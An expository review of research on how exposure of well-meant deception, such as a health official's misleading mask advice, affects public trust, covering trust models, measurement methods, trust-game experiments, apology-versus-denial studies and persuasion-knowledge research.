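# What happens to public trust when well-meant deception is exposed

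## What benevolent deception, exposure and trust mean, and how they are measured

Benevolent deception means intentionally misleading people to benefit them or third parties. Doctors practise it when they give a dying patient a more hopeful prognosis than they believe. Officials, scientists and campaigners sometimes practise it on the public, and when officials do, people also call it a noble lie. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long held that deception harms trust. *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) sets out to challenge that view for lies that help the listener.

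Suppose a health official has too few face masks for hospital staff. She believes masks would give the public some protection, but she tells people that masks do little good so that they leave the supply for hospitals. Months later, when supplies have recovered, she recommends masks to everyone, and a reporter gets her to explain why she had played them down. (The mask advice of early 2020 is a real parallel, though people still argue over how much of it was deception.) The public now learns both that the earlier advice was wrong and that she knew it. Either discovery could reduce their trust in her, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from separating the two effects.

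Exposure is the moment when the audience learns of the deception. Here, the adviser confessed. The audience could also have learned of it from a third party, such as a colleague who leaked her emails, or from events. Events are the weakest evidence of deceit of the three, because a wave of infections among people without masks would show that the advice was bad but not whether the adviser knew it was.

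### Lying, spin and concealment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that the speaker believes is false, with the intention that the other person believe it. In one of the entry's examples, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. If he believes this, he is not lying, even if the statement is false. It is an honest failure, meaning a wrong statement or a bad outcome without any intent to mislead.

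Deceiving covers more ground than lying. It means intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false, and it needs no false statement, or any statement at all. A person can deceive by keeping silent or by wearing a police uniform. In public life four forms matter most:

- A false statement, as when the official says that masks do not work while believing that they do.
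- Spin, which stresses some true facts and leaves out others so that the audience draws the conclusion the speaker wants. A close relative is the palter, a true statement chosen to mislead. Lupoli (2018), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*, gives the example of Bill Clinton, who told an interviewer that "there is no sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended, so the present tense was accurate.
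- Concealed uncertainty, where the speaker presents a guess as settled knowledge or hides how thin the evidence is. Exaggerating a danger and minimising it both often work this way.
- A concealed sponsor or identity. Every word of the message may be true, but the audience misjudges who is speaking and why, as when an industry pays for a group that poses as a citizens' campaign.

The boundary of deception is unclear, especially for omissions, since every briefing leaves something out. Lupoli counts an omission as deceptive when the speaker leaves out something she senses the listener expects to hear. A wife who tells her husband about her lunch but doesn't mention flossing her teeth has not deceived him, but she has if she also lost her job that day and kept quiet about it. He adds that researchers had not yet tested whether ordinary people draw the line in the same place. This matters for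 exposure because a press officer may see an omission as normal selection, while the audience, on finding out, calls it a lie.

Philosophers also disagree about whether deception has to succeed. Many treat "deceive" as a success verb, so a lie nobody believes is still a lie but deceives no one. This probably makes little difference to trust, because people who never believed an official's lie can still hold the attempt against her.

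### Whom the deceiver wants to help

Economists tend to sort lies by their results. Erat and Gneezy (2012), in *White lies*, call a lie altruistic if it leaves the liar worse off and the other person better off, and a "Pareto white lie" if it leaves both better off. Lupoli sorts lies by intention instead, because well-meant lies can go wrong. For example, a professor writes a student too glowing a reference, the student gets a job that is beyond him, and his employer soon fires him. This report also defines benevolent deception by intention, but the audience cannot see intentions and has to infer them from the lie and its outcome.

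Benevolent deception may be meant to help the hearer or a third party. The mask official lied mainly to help the nurses, and the people she misled were harmed. People would presumably find such a lie harder to forgive than one told for their own good, although those who care about nurses may not.

In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) distinguish two kinds of lies meant to benefit the person deceived. Some have an unequivocal benefit, while others, called paternalistic lies, require the deceiver to make assumptions about what is good for that person. Their examples of paternalistic lies include officials concealing a security threat to avoid a panic, when citizens might have preferred to know.

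Laboratory games can remove doubt about who gains from a lie. In one of Levine and Schweitzer's experiments, a "Sender" sees a simulated coin land on heads and reports the result to a "Receiver", who must name the side based only on that report. If the Receiver names the right side, the Sender gets $2 and the Receiver nothing. If the Receiver names the wrong side, the Sender gets $1.75 and the Receiver $1. A Sender who lies gives up 25 cents so that a stranger can get $1, and both players can see this once they know the payoffs. Health officials can't show the public a payoff table like that, so results from such games should be applied to public life with some caution. Real noble lies are nearly always paternalistic, or serve somebody other than the hearer, or both.

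### What trust is, and what it rests on

Following earlier organisational research, Levine and Schweitzer define trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it similarly, as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions whether or not one can monitor or control that person.

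Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any misconduct. Similarly, a shopper may wear a mask because the shop requires it. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him enough to bring him any.

They then name three beliefs that are grounds for trust but not trust itself. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so people may trust an epidemiologist on infection rates but not on school budgets. Benevolence is the extent to which the other person wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable, and people judge it by things like past consistency and whether words match deeds.

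Judgments of someone's ability, benevolence and integrity can change separately. An honest failure should count mainly against ability, while a selfish lie counts against both benevolence and integrity. A lie told out of kindness is evidence of poor integrity but also of benevolence, and it is not obvious which will weigh more. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager who is unscrupulous with others but devoted to one employee, for whom he finds resources at everyone else's expense. She has reason to think that he will look after her, but also reason to wonder how long it will be before he betrays her too. They leave open whether she should trust him. Levine and Schweitzer address the problem by distinguishing two kinds of trust. Benevolence-based trust is willingness to rely on someone's good intentions towards oneself, and integrity-based trust is willingness to rely on the truth of what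 that person says.

Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because a newcomer can learn about a person's integrity from others but learns about their benevolence only by dealing with them. Most citizens never deal with a senior health official in person. If the proposal carries over to public life, trust in officials should depend heavily on integrity, and exposed lies would tend to damage that trust even when they were well meant. The proposal is theoretical, though, and the model concerns two particular people inside an organisation. Mayer and colleagues deliberately leave out trust in people in general and trust as a social phenomenon.

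Trust in one speaker and trust in institutions need to be treated separately. Part of the difference comes from the person who trusts, since some people are more willing than others to trust anyone they know nothing about. Another part is how much people think about it. Mayer and colleagues borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust, where a person knowingly accepts a risk, and confidence, where a person never considers the alternatives, as when someone leaves home each morning without a weapon. Much reliance on institutions looks like confidence in this sense. For example, few people consider whether the water board is reliable before they drink tap water. Exposing a deception might make people consider whether to rely on an institution, even if they then decide to continue. It might also cause spillover, a loss of trust in people or bodies that took no part in the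 deception. A study can detect spillover only if it measures trust in them as well as in the deceiver.

### How researchers measure trust

Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie's *Models of Interpersonal Trust* (2006) describes two traditions. One treats trust as a choice, such as a cooperative move in a game. The other treats it as a state of mind made up of expectations, intentions and feelings.

The first tradition mainly uses the trust game. One player receives money and can keep it or pass it on. Whatever she passes grows, and the other player decides how much to return. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) uses a version in which the first player has $6 in each round. If she passes it, it becomes $18, and her partner can return any amount of it. Passing is a measure of trust because it makes financial sense only if she expects to get more than $6 back.

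The game's advantage is that it puts real money at stake, but passing money may also reflect a taste for risk or for equal shares, as Levine and Schweitzer acknowledge. Schweitzer and colleagues partly addressed this by adding an option that gave each player $3, so that people who did not trust their partner had another way to be generous. Hardly anyone took it. A more serious limit here is that the game measures fear of exploitation, which concerns benevolence-based trust, and gives little evidence of whether people believe what they hear. Levine and Schweitzer devised a separate game for that, Rely-or-Verify, in which the decision depends on whether the partner seems honest.

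Rating scales can ask about competence, care and honesty separately. Mayer and Davis (1999) did this in a 14-month field study, *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, and found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised employees' trust in top management through their beliefs about all three. However, respondents lose nothing by giving an inaccurate rating, so someone who rates a politician as dishonest may only be expressing a party preference.

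Polls that repeat the same question over the years are often the only record of public trust before a scandal. Their questions tend to be broad. Answers to "How much do you trust scientists?" don't separate views of ability, benevolence and integrity, or views of the one scientist in the news from views of all the others. If each wave interviews new people, researchers cannot tell who changed their minds. Many other events also happen between waves, and any of them may have affected trust.

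Researchers can also infer trust from behaviour outside the laboratory, such as whether people get vaccinated. The stakes are real, and nobody is answering to please an interviewer. But this behaviour shows cooperation, which can change independently of trust. Vaccination rates can hold up while trust falls, because an employer requires the vaccine or a family doctor recommends it, and they can drop simply because the clinic has moved across town.

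Lewicki and colleagues complain that most studies measure trust at a single point in time, which is true of much of this work. The effect of exposure is a change in trust, so a single measurement taken afterwards is little use for assessing it.

### Separating the deception from everything else

Suppose a poll finds that 70% of people trusted the mask official before her admission and 58% afterwards. The lie may not have caused all of that 12-point fall. Some of it may be due to the bad outcome, since people who followed the advice fell ill and would have been angry with an honest adviser too. The opposition may also have spent those months attacking her, and trust in officials may have been falling anyway.

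The harm done by the lie can be measured against two alternatives. One is an honest message, in which the official says at the start that masks help and asks people to leave them for the nurses. An official deciding whether to deceive needs this comparison, and it has to include the drawbacks of honesty, such as shoppers who ignore the request. The other is an honest failure, in which she sincerely believes that masks do little and turns out to be wrong. This comparison isolates the effect of the deception, because the advice and the resulting harm are the same and only the intent differs.

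A lot of research has used neither. Levine and Schweitzer argue that earlier experimenters confounded deception with selfishness, because the lies they studied also took something from the victim. Schweitzer and colleagues came closer to separating the two. Every participant met a partner who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round, but only half the participants first received messages promising a substantial return. Any difference between the two groups is therefore due to the false promise, not the lost money. But the partner who sent no message still chose to keep everything in the first two rounds, so the study compares deception with silent selfishness rather than with an honest mistake.

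A randomised vignette can get closer. Participants read a short story about an official, and each is randomly assigned one version: in one she says masks don't work although she knows they do, in another she says so because she is sincerely mistaken, and in a third she tells the truth. Because assignment is random, the groups will on average be alike in their politics and initial trust, so a difference in their ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the text. The weakness is that the situation is unrealistic. The official is fictional, participants usually rate her minutes later, and the story states outright that she lied, whereas real exposures tend to come with partial denials and commentary from the official's enemies.

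Difference-in-differences is a method for real events. It needs two groups, one that the event affected and one that it did not, with a measurement of each before and after. The researcher works out the change in each group and subtracts one from the other:

effect = (after − before, affected group) − (after − before, comparison group)

In an invented example, the mask official serves one region, and officials in the next region gave the same wrong advice in good faith. Trust falls from 70% to 58% in her region and from 66% to 61% in theirs. The exposed lie is therefore estimated to have lowered trust by 12 minus 5, or 7 percentage points. The subtraction removes any lasting difference between the regions, such as the initial four-point gap, and anything that affected both equally, including the general decline in trust.

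The estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that trust in the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the exposure. Researchers can check whether it did so in earlier years, but they can't observe what would have happened without the exposure. If her opponents campaigned harder in her region because of an election there, the 7 points include the effect of their campaigning. If people in the neighbouring region also heard about her admission and grew suspicious of their own officials, the method understates the damage. If officials in that region had given good advice from the start, the estimate would again combine the effect of the lie with that of the bad outcome. When a scandal reaches a whole country at once, there may be no unaffected group to use for comparison.

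## Whether an exposed lie costs more than an honest failure, and how far trust recovers

### What a warning is worth

A warning is informative only if the source would probably stay quiet when there is no threat. An exposed lie makes people doubt that it would. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much this doubt can matter.

Suppose people think a threat has a 0.2 probability of being real. An honest source warns of it with probability 0.9 if it is real and, by mistake, with probability 0.05 if it isn't. Other sources are indiscriminate and warn with probability 0.9 either way. People can't tell which kind of source they are hearing, but they believe a share q of sources are indiscriminate.

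If the threat is real, every source warns with probability 0.9. If it isn't, the probability of a warning is

0.05 × (1 − q) + 0.9 × q = 0.05 + 0.85q

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the threat is real, given a warning. It divides the probability of a true warning by the probability of any warning:

belief = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ [0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (0.05 + 0.85q)] = 0.18 ÷ (0.22 + 0.68q)

- If q = 0, belief rises from 0.2 to 0.18 ÷ 0.22, or 0.82.
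- If q = 0.1, it rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.288, or about 0.63.
- If q = 0.6, it rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.628, or about 0.29.
- If q = 1, it stays at 0.2, and the warning has no effect at all.

One indiscriminate source in ten is therefore enough to remove nearly a third of a warning's effect.

For a given q, the loss of belief is the same whether a source would warn regardless because she sells burglar alarms or because she thinks frightened people look after themselves better. Motive can still matter in ways the formula leaves out. People might guess that a kind source would mislead them on only a few subjects, and so use a smaller q for everything else. They might also want her help more than her information.

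The same numbers show how a lie differs from an honest failure. A listener who puts the probability that a source is indiscriminate at q = 0.1 hears a warning and later learns that there was no threat. An indiscriminate source was 18 times as likely as an honest one to give that false alarm (0.9 against 0.05), so q rises to 0.67. If the source then warns of another threat that seemed as unlikely as the first, the listener's belief in that threat reaches only 0.27.

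Suppose leaked emails show that she would have warned whatever the facts were. The listener's probability that she is indiscriminate rises to 1, so her next warning leaves his belief at 0.2. If an inquiry clears her instead, he knows that she is honest but may conclude that she makes more mistakes than he thought. If he raises his estimate of her error rate from 0.05 to 0.1, her next warning brings his belief to 0.69.

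In the example, a proven lie leaves trust at 0.20, far below the 0.69 that remains after a failure people accept as honest, but only slightly below the 0.27 that remains after an unexplained false alarm. An official who was wrong in good faith may lose almost as much trust as a liar if she can't show her good faith. The example exaggerates the damage from a proven lie because it is based on the assumption that anyone who has lied once would always lie.

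*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how one agent decides whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, when only actions can communicate reliability. In these models, people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, but in some situations they benefit from exploiting the reputation they have built. This makes trust harder to recover. After a scandal, a reformed source and a patient liar may both give accurate information for a while, so accurate information is weaker evidence of reform than it seems.

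### A trust game with and without lies

Schweitzer and colleagues estimated the size of the loss of trust, which theory does not predict, in an experiment with 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22. Participants played seven rounds of the trust game with a fictitious partner who returned nothing twice and then $9 a round. The experimenters set these returns and wrote the partner's messages by hand. After each round, even participants who had kept their money learned what the partner would have returned.

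Half the participants received false promises. Before round 1 the partner offered to return $12, and before round 2, after returning nothing, he wrote that he would "really return $12 this time". The other half received a sheet showing that the partner had chosen not to send a message. Before round 3 the partner sent a promise, an apology, both or neither. This made eight conditions, with 30 to 39 people in each.

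The false promises led more participants to pass their money in the first two rounds. Among those who received no message before round 3, 71% of the participants who had been lied to passed their money in those rounds, compared with 45% of the others. The table shows what happened afterwards. The percentages can be calculated from the average earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues report, because each pass raised the pair's total from $6 to $18.

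| Message before round 3 | Rounds 3–6, no lies | Rounds 3–6, lies | Long run, no lies | Long run, lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% | 89% | 52% |
| Promise | 86% | 47% | 90% | 60% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% | 92% | 58% |
| Promise and apology | 79% | 50% | 86% | 73% |

The lies damaged trust mainly by slowing its recovery. Among people who received no further message, those who had heard lies were no less likely to pass in round 3 than those who had not, when both groups had just seen their partner keep everything twice. The gap then grew to 15 percentage points in round 4, 30 in round 5 and 36 in round 6, so measuring trust only in round 3 would have missed the harm.

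The long-run figures come from a fitted curve, since nobody played more than seven rounds. For rounds 3 to 6 the model is

log-odds of passing in round r = a + A − B × e^(−d(r − 3))

*a* is the individual's readiness to trust, *A* is the level the group eventually reaches, *B* is how far below that level the group is in round 3, and *d* is the speed of recovery. Over the rounds, the last term approaches zero, leaving *a* + *A*. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate the long-run gap, the difference between the two groups at that point, at 0.37 in the probability of passing.

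The study's conclusion that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers seems too strong. The long-run gap has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from a few points to about 70. A curve fitted to four rounds also can't reliably distinguish people who will never trust fully from people who need ten fair rounds instead of four. The 36-point gap in round 6 is a much firmer result, with a standard error of 7 points.

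Averaged over all the message conditions in the game, the lying partner would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, against $8.53 for the partner who made no promises. In rounds 3 to 6, he would have earned $3.95 a round against $6.48. By this rough calculation, lying gained him about $7 in the first two rounds and lost him about $10 in the next four. By the same reasoning, an official who needs the public's cooperation only once might gain by lying, but one who will need it again for years probably would not.

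Just before round 7 the experimenters announced that it was the last, and participants passed much less often than in round 6. That fits Sobel's account, because a partner with no future rounds to protect has a reason to exploit their trust, and people seem to have expected him to. The survey at the end suggests that participants' opinions of him had recovered even less than their behaviour, although he had by then offered fair returns five times in a row. They rated his trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.48 among those who had received no messages and 2.21 among those who had received only the lies.

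There are several reasons to be careful with these results:

- The false promises persuaded more people to pass, so more of the deceived participants actually lost money in the first two rounds. Some of the later gap could be due to those losses. Against this, people who passed early (and were burned) tended to recover faster, but Schweitzer and colleagues point out that they did not vary this experimentally.
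- The partner lied twice, and told the second lie immediately after the first had failed. The study does not show what a single lie would have cost.
- He lied to take the participants' money. Whether people are more forgiving of a lie told for their own benefit is a separate question, with its own experiments.
- The participants were students dealing with an anonymous stranger for an hour and a half. Schweitzer and colleagues cite theoretical work which suggests that a betrayal does more harm in an established relationship.
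- The design favours recovery, because everybody saw the partner's fair returns whether or not they passed. People who stop listening to a health agency won't notice that its advice has become reliable.

The last two points suggest that trust could recover more slowly in real life than in the game. But an official's lie seldom takes money directly from anyone, and most people have other things to think about, which could make recovery faster.

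### What promises and apologies did

Before round 3, the partner gave some participants his word that he would return $9 in every round, including the last. Among participants who had not heard lies, this promise raised the probability of passing in round 3 by 58 percentage points. The advantage fell to 35 points in round 4 and 15 in round 5, and disappeared in the long run as people who received no promise caught up by watching what the partner did.

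After lies, the same promise was worth about 7 points in round 3. A promise lets an honest person regain trust before she has had time to prove herself. Someone whose last two promises were false has largely lost that option and has to wait for her conduct to persuade people. A health agency may not have that much time before the next epidemic.

The apology had little effect. Among people who had not heard lies, it raised passing in round 3 by a statistically insignificant 6 points, and the effect was no larger among those who had heard them. However, the apology was limited. The partner called himself a screw-up and was sorry for "taking so much", but he gave no explanation, offered no money back and never mentioned the false promises. Schweitzer and colleagues used wording that would make sense in every condition, and they accept that an apology for the deception itself might have worked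 better.

They also suggest why apologies seemed more useful in earlier experiments. Most of those experiments asked people to judge a character in a story, often in general terms such as whether he was a good person, and it is easy to think better of a fictional offender who says sorry. Schweitzer and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had to decide whether to risk $6 on the offender.

A promise combined with an apology looks more effective after lies, with an estimated long-run passing rate of 73%, compared with 52% for no message. But each group had only 31 people, and the long-run estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance.

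### Mistakes, misconduct and false denials

Nobody in the trust game makes an honest mistake, but *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) kept the bad outcome the same and varied whether it was a mistake or deliberate. Students took the part of a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a video of a job interview. The recruiter tells the applicant that staff at her former employer said she had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Depending on the version, they said she did this because she did not know the tax rules well enough or that she did it on purpose.

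A pilot study with 71 students measured their opinions of the applicant immediately before the allegation and again immediately after it, before she had replied. All the scales run from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Mistake: before | Mistake: after | Deliberate: before | Deliberate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.64 | 2.68 | 5.57 | 3.68 |
| Integrity | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.11 | 2.14 |
| Likelihood of hiring her | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.84 | 2.00 |
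| Willingness to take a risk on her | 3.91 | 2.43 | 3.63 | 2.15 |

Deliberate misconduct lowered the accountant's perceived integrity by 3.0 points, compared with 1.8 when she did not know the rules, and it did more harm to her chances of being hired. But people's willingness to take a risk on her, such as giving her a critical task without supervision, fell by 1.5 points in both versions. When the public needs an official's advice to be correct, they may likewise be as reluctant to rely on one who made a mistake as on one who lied. The difference between a lie and a mistake could then be large in polls about the official's honesty but small in polls about whether people will follow her next advice.

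The misconduct in this story was aimed at the tax authorities, not the manager. Kim and colleagues' second main study, with 444 students, included a lie to the person whose trust was at stake. The applicant either apologised or denied the allegation and blamed office politics. Participants then read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found her guilty or innocent. If she had denied the allegation and the board found her guilty, the manager knew she had lied to the firm.

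In two cases, the applicant made the same mistake through ignorance and the board confirmed it. When she had admitted the mistake, participants rated her integrity at 4.60 and the likelihood of hiring her at 4.21. When she had falsely denied it, the ratings were 2.62 and 2.85. Her perceived competence hardly differed, at 4.30 after the admission and 4.10 after the denial. The false denial thus lowered her integrity rating to the level of an applicant who had cheated on purpose and admitted it, at 2.63.

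The lie does not account for all of that difference. The applicant who admitted the mistake also expressed regret and said it would not happen again, and either of these could have helped her. Still, this comparison is the closest these experiments come to measuring how much deception damages trust when the failure is the same. It suggests that an official who covers up an honest failure can lose the main advantage of having been honest.

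Kim and colleagues explain the results by how people reason from single acts. A surgeon who completes a difficult operation has shown that she is skilled, and one bad operation doesn't prove otherwise, because skilled surgeons have bad days. People judge honesty the other way round. An honest act proves little, because dishonest people behave honestly most of the time, when it suits them or somebody is watching. But people believe that honest people do not cheat, so they take one dishonest act as proof of bad character, and later good behaviour does little to change their minds.

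### Whether to apologise or deny

This reasoning implies that people who have failed through incompetence should apologise, since admitting the failure does them little harm and their promise to improve is believable. An apology from someone accused of dishonesty confirms the dishonesty, so a denial might serve them better. Kim and colleagues first tested this in a study of 200 students, who heard the allegation and the applicant's reply but never learned whether the allegation was true.

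After the alleged mistake, participants rated the applicant's integrity at 5.32 if she apologised and 4.27 if she denied it. After the alleged deliberate act, the order reversed, and they rated her integrity at 2.73 if she apologised and 4.39 if she denied it. Their likelihood of hiring her followed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

The pilot study gives some idea of how complete the repair was, although its ratings came from different people. An apology for the mistake restored her perceived integrity to its level before the allegation. An apology for deliberate misconduct recovered only about a fifth of what she had lost. In most cases the ratings stayed below their original level, and Kim and colleagues describe both responses as partial solutions.

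When the board confirmed that the applicant had cheated on purpose, people who had heard her deny it rated her integrity no higher than people who had heard her apologise (2.72 versus 2.63). They were also much less likely to hire her (2.82 versus 4.07). Kim and colleagues nevertheless worry that the penalty for lying is too small. On most of their measures, a guilty applicant lost almost nothing by lying first, and she gained a good deal if nobody ever proved her guilt. An official accused of deception would be similarly tempted to deny it.

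Politicians appear to benefit from denial as well. Kim and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment in which people watched a simulated debate where one candidate accused the other of sexual or financial misconduct. The accused candidate won more votes, and seemed more honest, after denying the charge than after apologising.

Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis write in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (2017) that later experiments on individuals found the same pattern. One of these, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues' *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), added reticence to the comparison, but it is by the same four researchers as the original study, so it is not an independent check. Fuoli and colleagues ran an independent test, which examined trust in an organisation rather than a person.

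In one experiment, 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read two newspaper articles about an invented energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, investigations were still under way and the supposed recipients denied taking any money. In the strong-evidence version, hidden-camera footage showed an official accepting a bribe from one of the executives. The second article, dated two days later, reported either that the company had admitted the bribery and apologised or that it had denied everything.

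As Fuoli and colleagues expected, denial restored more trust than apology when the evidence was weak. They expected apology to work better when the evidence was strong, but even with the footage as evidence, denial led to higher ratings of the company's integrity and benevolence. It did as well as apology on perceived ability and willingness to rely on the company.

This is compatible with what happened after the accountancy board's ruling. People may give an accused party the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is footage, but an official ruling that comes after the denial leaves very little doubt. Denial probably works until someone can prove it false, and in real cases the evidence often takes months or years to accumulate. Fuoli and colleagues studied only the immediate aftermath and described their result as short-term, so it does not show that a company or government would be better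 off denying a charge that later proves true.

Apologies had mostly worked better in earlier experiments on companies. Fuoli and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the scenarios, which tended to involve plane crashes, faulty products and other accidents. People may see an accident as a failure of competence, and Kim and colleagues would also expect an apology to work better after that kind of failure. Most of those experiments also measured a company's image or reputation, not whether people would rely on it.

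These findings are discouraging for the health official who played down masks. By admitting that she knew the truth, she turns what could have passed for an honest failure into a proven lie. Her reputation might have suffered less if she had denied it and never been caught. But the experiments don't include anyone in her exact position. Kim and colleagues' applicant had no excuse for cheating, and the energy company bribed people for profit, whereas the official can explain that she was trying to protect nurses. She also admitted the lie without waiting for a ruling against her. People might give her credit for that over time, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to find out.

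### Whether trust is easier to lose than to regain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is fragile. Later researchers summarise him as saying that trust takes a long time to build, can be destroyed in moments, and may never return. This idea, often called the asymmetry principle, is common in writing about risk and public opinion. Kim and colleagues draw on it to suggest that people remember details of a betrayal, and that these memories keep trust low even when the offender tries to show that she has changed.

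The trust game contradicts the general claim that trust is fragile. Participants whose partner had twice kept all the money but told no lies became willing to trust him after a few fair rounds. An estimated 89% would have passed their money in the long run, about twice the 45% who did so in the first two rounds. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that lasting damage requires deception, and their data support the narrower claim that trust lost through lies returns more slowly than trust lost through bad behaviour alone.

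Kim and colleagues' explanation restricts the principle in a similar way. If one success is better evidence of competence than one failure is of incompetence, a reputation for competence should be fairly easy to restore. Only a reputation for honesty would be easy to lose and hard to regain. In public life, this means a forecaster who has been wrong can recover by being right, but one caught lying benefits much less from being right.

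The strength of the asymmetry should also depend on what people thought beforehand. The warning example shows why. A listener can learn about a source either from a false alarm or from the source's silence when there is no threat. An honest source stays silent in that situation with probability 0.95, and an indiscriminate one with probability 0.1.

A trusting listener, who starts with a 0.1 probability that the source is indiscriminate, raises that estimate by 57 percentage points after a false alarm. After a correct silence he lowers it by only 9 points, because it was already low. His trust is therefore much easier to lose than to gain. A suspicious listener, who starts at 0.6, raises his estimate by 36 points after a false alarm and lowers it by 46 after a correct silence, so the correct silence has the larger effect. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but each listener changes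 his estimate most when an event surprises him.

An exposed lie would then do the most damage among people who had trusted the source, because the others have less trust to lose. A survey of the whole population could show a modest average fall in trust even if trust fell sharply among former supporters and hardly at all among critics. However, the calculation assumes that suspicious people take good conduct at face value. If they suspect that the source is behaving well only until the next opportunity to lie, as Sobel's account of cashing in would lead them to, correct silences will persuade them much less.

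The experiments offer only indirect evidence about prior attitudes. In the trust game, participants who passed readily in the early rounds also recovered their trust more quickly after the betrayal. That fits the idea that some people are generally more trusting, but it goes against the expectation that the most trusting people stay the most disappointed. Fuoli and colleagues found that participants who distrusted corporations in general were slightly less willing to rely on the accused company, with a correlation of −0.15, but rated its integrity no lower than others did. The newspaper articles may have outweighed participants' earlier views of business. The company was also invented, so participants had no prior opinion of it. An audience that has listened to the same health agency for twenty years may well respond differently.

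In the example, honest and indiscriminate sources both warn of real threats with probability 0.9, so a correct warning doesn't help a listener tell which kind he is hearing. A source that people suspect of exaggerating therefore can't dispel the suspicion by being right about the next danger. People have to see it decline to raise an alarm when it could have, and those who most need to see this have often stopped paying attention.

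## How people react when they notice an attempt to persuade them

Participants in the trust game could easily tell that their partner had lied, because they never received the money. Most persuasion is harder to detect, and people's reactions depend on what they notice. People who recognize a tactic may work out what the persuader wants and trust him less, while those who feel pushed may get angry and refuse. Psychologists study these reactions as two separate processes, persuasion knowledge and reactance, although a single event can trigger both.

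If the health official in the mask example had ordered people to stop buying masks, everyone would have known what she wanted, and some would have bought masks out of resentment. She avoided that reaction by telling people that masks did little good. But when people later learned why she had said it, they began to wonder what else she had said for effect.

### Working out what the persuader wants

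*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) criticized theories of persuasion for ignoring what ordinary people know about persuasion. Persuasion knowledge is what people believe about persuaders' goals and tactics, and they use it to interpret and resist a message. Friestad and Wright propose that consumers also use it to form opinions of the product and the seller.

Suppose a traveller reads on a hotel website that only two rooms are left. She recognises the notice as a possible sales tactic and infers that it is meant to make her book before she compares prices. She now treats it as evidence about the website rather than about the rooms. She thinks less of the site and may start to doubt its customer reviews as well.

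People don't always go through all of these steps. A traveller may recognise the tactic and think it fair, since people judge whether a tactic is appropriate as well as whether it works. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) similarly note in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* that people can cope with persuasion without resisting it. For example, a patient who notices that his doctor is dwelling on the encouraging facts may be grateful.

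People often don't infer a motive. The course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* summarise a 2000 paper by Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani, who found that whether people infer one depends on how easily it comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. In their experiments, a shop assistant compliments a customer. If the compliment comes before a sale, the motive is obvious and even a busy customer doubts the assistant's sincerity. After a sale, the motive is less obvious. Onlookers with nothing else to think about still suspected one, but people in the customer's position were busier and found the assistant more sincere.

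A citizen listening to health advice in an epidemic is more like the busy customer, because he has plenty to think about and does not expect a health agency to be trying to persuade him. When a reporter publishes the official's real reasons, the citizen learns the motive without having to work it out. The news can change many people's minds on the same morning, even if few of them would have detected the deception themselves.

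Isaac and Calder write in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (2025) that the original article has grown in importance. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, pools the results of earlier studies. Most of them found that persuasion knowledge made people more resistant and lowered their opinion of what the marketer had done, but the results varied considerably. The harm to the marketer was greater when people felt that a pitch was aimed at them personally, or when they did not know the product. It was smaller when they were highly involved in the decision, perhaps because they looked harder at the product. Much of the evidence on persuasion knowledge still concerns advertising, so applying it to officials takes some guesswork.

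Eisend and colleagues provide more detailed figures, pooled from 61 papers on sponsored content such as product placements in films and paid blog posts. In each experiment, only some people saw a notice revealing the sponsorship. A positive correlation in the table means the notice increased the response.

| Response | Pooled correlation | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 | 50 |
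| Understanding that it was meant to persuade | 0.26 | 63 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or feeling deceived | 0.11 | 32 |
| Credibility of the source or message | −0.13 | 82 |
| Attitude towards the brand | −0.11 | 89 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise act | −0.02 (not significant) | 66 |

To see what the credibility figure means, convert the correlation *r* into *d*, the gap between the averages of two equally large groups, in standard deviations:

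d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) = −0.264 ÷ 0.991 = −0.27

If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical reader who saw no notice would rate the content as more credible than about 60% of readers who saw one did. If the notice made no difference, the figure would be 50%. The effect is modest, and it is an average across experiments whose results differed by much more than chance would explain.

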